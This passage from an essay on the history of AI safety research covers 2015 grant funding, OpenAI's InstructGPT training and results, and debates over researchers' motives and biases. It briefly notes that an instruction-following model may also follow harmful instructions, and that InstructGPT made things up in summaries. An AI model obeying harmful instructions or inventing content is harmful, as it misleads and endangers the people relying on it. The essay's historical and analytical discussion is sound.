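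MIRI's grant was among the larger ones, so the reviewers were not hostile to the approach. But they also gave $196,650, more than five times Kumar's sum, to a project at IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory where Mark Ring had worked on the delusion box. The project proposed to replace proofs with testing, so that a system would change itself in small, reversible steps and keep the changes that experience supported. According to the project's summary, the usual proof technique "requires unrealistic assumptions about our world, thus not proving much at all".

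Formal work's small share of the grants could reflect the reviewers' preferences, if they rejected many such proposals, or the applicants', if few were submitted. Nobody outside the process knows how many formal proposals were rejected. The $7 million for AI safety drew in people who worked on anomaly detection, program verification and ethics, but it brought hardly anyone new into the mathematics of ideal agents.

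The programme helped pay for a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt organised at ICML in 2016, and its grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers within about a year and a half. Russell also persuaded the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of American computer science, to include similar language in one of its own calls for proposals.

### Turning GPT-3 into a product

Companies had a much stronger reason to pay for safety research once it improved something they sold. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict the next word of internet text. It could do many things but did not reliably do what users asked. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger gives the example of somebody who wants the French for "apple". They could type a list with "strawberry" beside "fraise" and "orange" beside "orange", then "apple" with nothing beside it, and GPT-3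 would continue the pattern with "pomme". Few customers wanted to invent such prompts, although some people enjoyed it.

OpenAI's alignment team solved much of this with a larger version of the method behind the 2017 backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Forty contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, most of which contractors had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
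2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers. A reward model learned from these rankings, as in the backflip experiment.
3. The researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scored highly, on another 31,000 requests that needed no human labels.

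The researchers called the result InstructGPT. When both models had 175 billion weights, contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points) when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few worked examples to copy, as a skilled user would. They also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion weights to the full-sized GPT-3, though the smaller model was far cheaper to run.

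The judges came from the group whose preferences had shaped the model, which could have biased the results in its favour. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But people can prefer a false answer. In tasks such as summarising a document, where the model should use only the information it is given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

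OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains why training GPT-3 to follow instructions was good business. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, so it could not have taught the model much. It mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. In January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting model, InstructGPT, the default for its paying customers, and said this was the first time its alignment research had gone into a product.

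OpenAI's first version of the training made the model worse at some standard academic tasks, a drop in performance that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". OpenAI warned that developers are less likely to adopt a method that lowers performance this way, and largely removed the drop by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. Much of the formal work could never have appealed to developers commercially, because customers would notice no benefit from a corrigible agent, for example, until somebody needed to switch it off. Commercial usefulness and safety can even conflict. OpenAI conceded that a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones.

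### Krueger's claim

Krueger thinks AI researchers took up alignment because its methods made language models useful, not out of curiosity or fear of extinction. The lack of curiosity surprised him, because alignment offered the sort of new, foundational problem that scientists usually love. He dates the surge in interest to 2020, and says that within a few years the usual attitude was that of course there was an alignment problem, but that it wouldn't kill anyone.

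He also remembers an intermediate stage when students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had this conversation about half a dozen times at every conference, and he had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning. He was known for the subject, so the students who approached him were not a random sample. But professors decide whom to admit and which projects to fund, so an interested student could easily end up not working on alignment. Career incentives can discourage research even when nobody has a low opinion of it, because a supervisor who has only seen students get jobs by publishing on benchmarks is being sensible in advising them to do the same.

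Some interest in AI safety clearly predates the commercial products. In December 2016 the blogger Peter (2016) recalled in *The AI Safety Landscape* that Yudkowsky had complained two and a half years earlier, somewhat plausibly, that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on such risks. Now Peter had trouble telling one of MIRI's talks from a talk by somebody with fairly mainstream affiliations. He gave much of the credit to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The 2015 grants, the ICML workshop and the first company safety teams all came at least three years before GPT-3, when no one was selling a chatbot that required safety work.

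InstructGPT, the best-known commercial application of AI safety research, is even better evidence, because two of the people who made it had received grants from a fund that Musk set up because of worries about advanced AI. In the 2015 grant round, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, received $50,000 to study how a machine could act as a person would have told it to. Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, received $99,750 for a project on programs that take requests too literally. Asked for a word that starts with the letter *a*, such a program might answer just "a". Ouyang wanted to use research on how people infer each other's intentions to make the program's answers helpful as well as correct, which is close to what InstructGPT later did for language models.

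Krueger's claim is therefore wrong about the few dozen people who built the methods but much more accurate about the thousands who adopted them. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that, as far as he knows, he was only the second person ever to enter the field largely out of worry about extinction. But he also recalls that in 2021 and 2022, professors at least as experienced as he was began telling him they were seriously afraid. They had come to fear the models partly because the models worked, so usefulness and fear are hard to separate after 2020.

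The meaning of "alignment" also changed. Safety researchers had used it for the problem of making an AI *want* what its users want, so that it would be safe to leave unsupervised. Krueger says that machine learning researchers came to use it for getting language models to *do* what people want, including when a model fails only because it doesn't know how. He doubts that success at this shows whether a model is trustworthy. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues more sharply that alignment researchers are working on the old business problem of making something customers will buy, rather than preventing human extinction.

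Larger grants followed the same change. In a later round, Open Philanthropy gave $15.7 million, more than twice the 2015 total, to alignment projects at universities including Princeton, Stanford and Toronto, and required all of them to work with deep learning systems. By then a professor could build a career on AI safety, but not on formal models such as AIXI.

### Convenient beliefs

Krueger has a less charitable explanation for the years before that. Deep learning had been the underdog for decades, and its leaders, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, were just starting to succeed when journalists began asking whether their work might end the world. He thinks that considering whether success might be bad news would have spoiled the occasion. This is motivated reasoning, in which people reach a conclusion partly because it is welcome but believe they have weighed the evidence fairly, so asking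 them whether they are sincere cannot detect it.

Comparing people with different interests is more informative. If deep learning's success made concern about AI's dangers unwelcome, researchers who gained nothing from deep learning should have stayed open to that concern after 2012. The evidence fits this fairly well, since Russell and Nilsson took the danger seriously and neither had built a career on neural networks. Researchers should also have been more open before 2012, but the evidence fits this badly. AAAI's panel was already sceptical in 2009, when neural networks were out of fashion, and Littman dismissed the danger in 2011.

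LeCun and Bengio were also skeptical of forecasts they would have liked to be true. LeCun dismissed Kurzweil's promises as readily as he dismissed anyone's warnings, and Bengio complained that people overestimated AI's progress, which was unlikely to attract investors. Both seem to have sincerely doubted that AI would advance quickly.

The quality of the objections points the other way, though weakly. GiveWell spent some time looking for sophisticated arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for, and asked senior computer scientists for them. It found the arguments largely unconvincing. Many dealt with conscious machines that turn resentful, and ignored the more serious worry about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. Motivated reasoners tend to stop thinking once they have an answer they like, but people who have barely considered a question also give poor answers,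 and Krueger himself found that most of his colleagues hadn't thought about it. (GiveWell was not a neutral judge either, because it was working with Open Philanthropy, which had already made AI risk a priority.)

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed the 2015 open letter, and people determined to deny the problem would probably not have done so. But they gave up nothing by signing, and GiveWell could not tell whether the signers really supported research on losing control of AI or had not looked closely at what they were endorsing.

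A researcher's admission of bias is evidence about only that researcher. Bengio has admitted that this sort of bias helped him look away from the risks, but Hinton expected governments to misuse AI and carried on with his research anyway. Hinton's interests affected what he did without obviously distorting what he believed. A survey that asked the same researchers the same questions before and after they moved from a university to a company would be much better evidence, provided the technology had changed little in between.

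Safety researchers also have financial and career interests. MIRI depended on donors who believed that advanced AI was dangerous, and the largest grant of 2015 went to a centre under Bostrom, whose book had made the danger famous. Open Philanthropy noticed a conflict of interest when the Future of Life Institute advised it on the proposals while also asking it for money. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's figures had led it to expect. Krueger now runs an organisation that exists to warn people about AI. Safety staff at companies are instead tempted to believe that their methods work.

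Formal researchers believed that only a principled mathematical understanding could make a very capable AI safe. Like the sceptics' beliefs, this one was convenient, since it suited people who were good at logic and had little experience of training neural networks. That doesn't make either group wrong, and some formal researchers did judge against their own interests. Dewey, for example, had written an early formal paper but came to doubt that MIRI's programme would help much.
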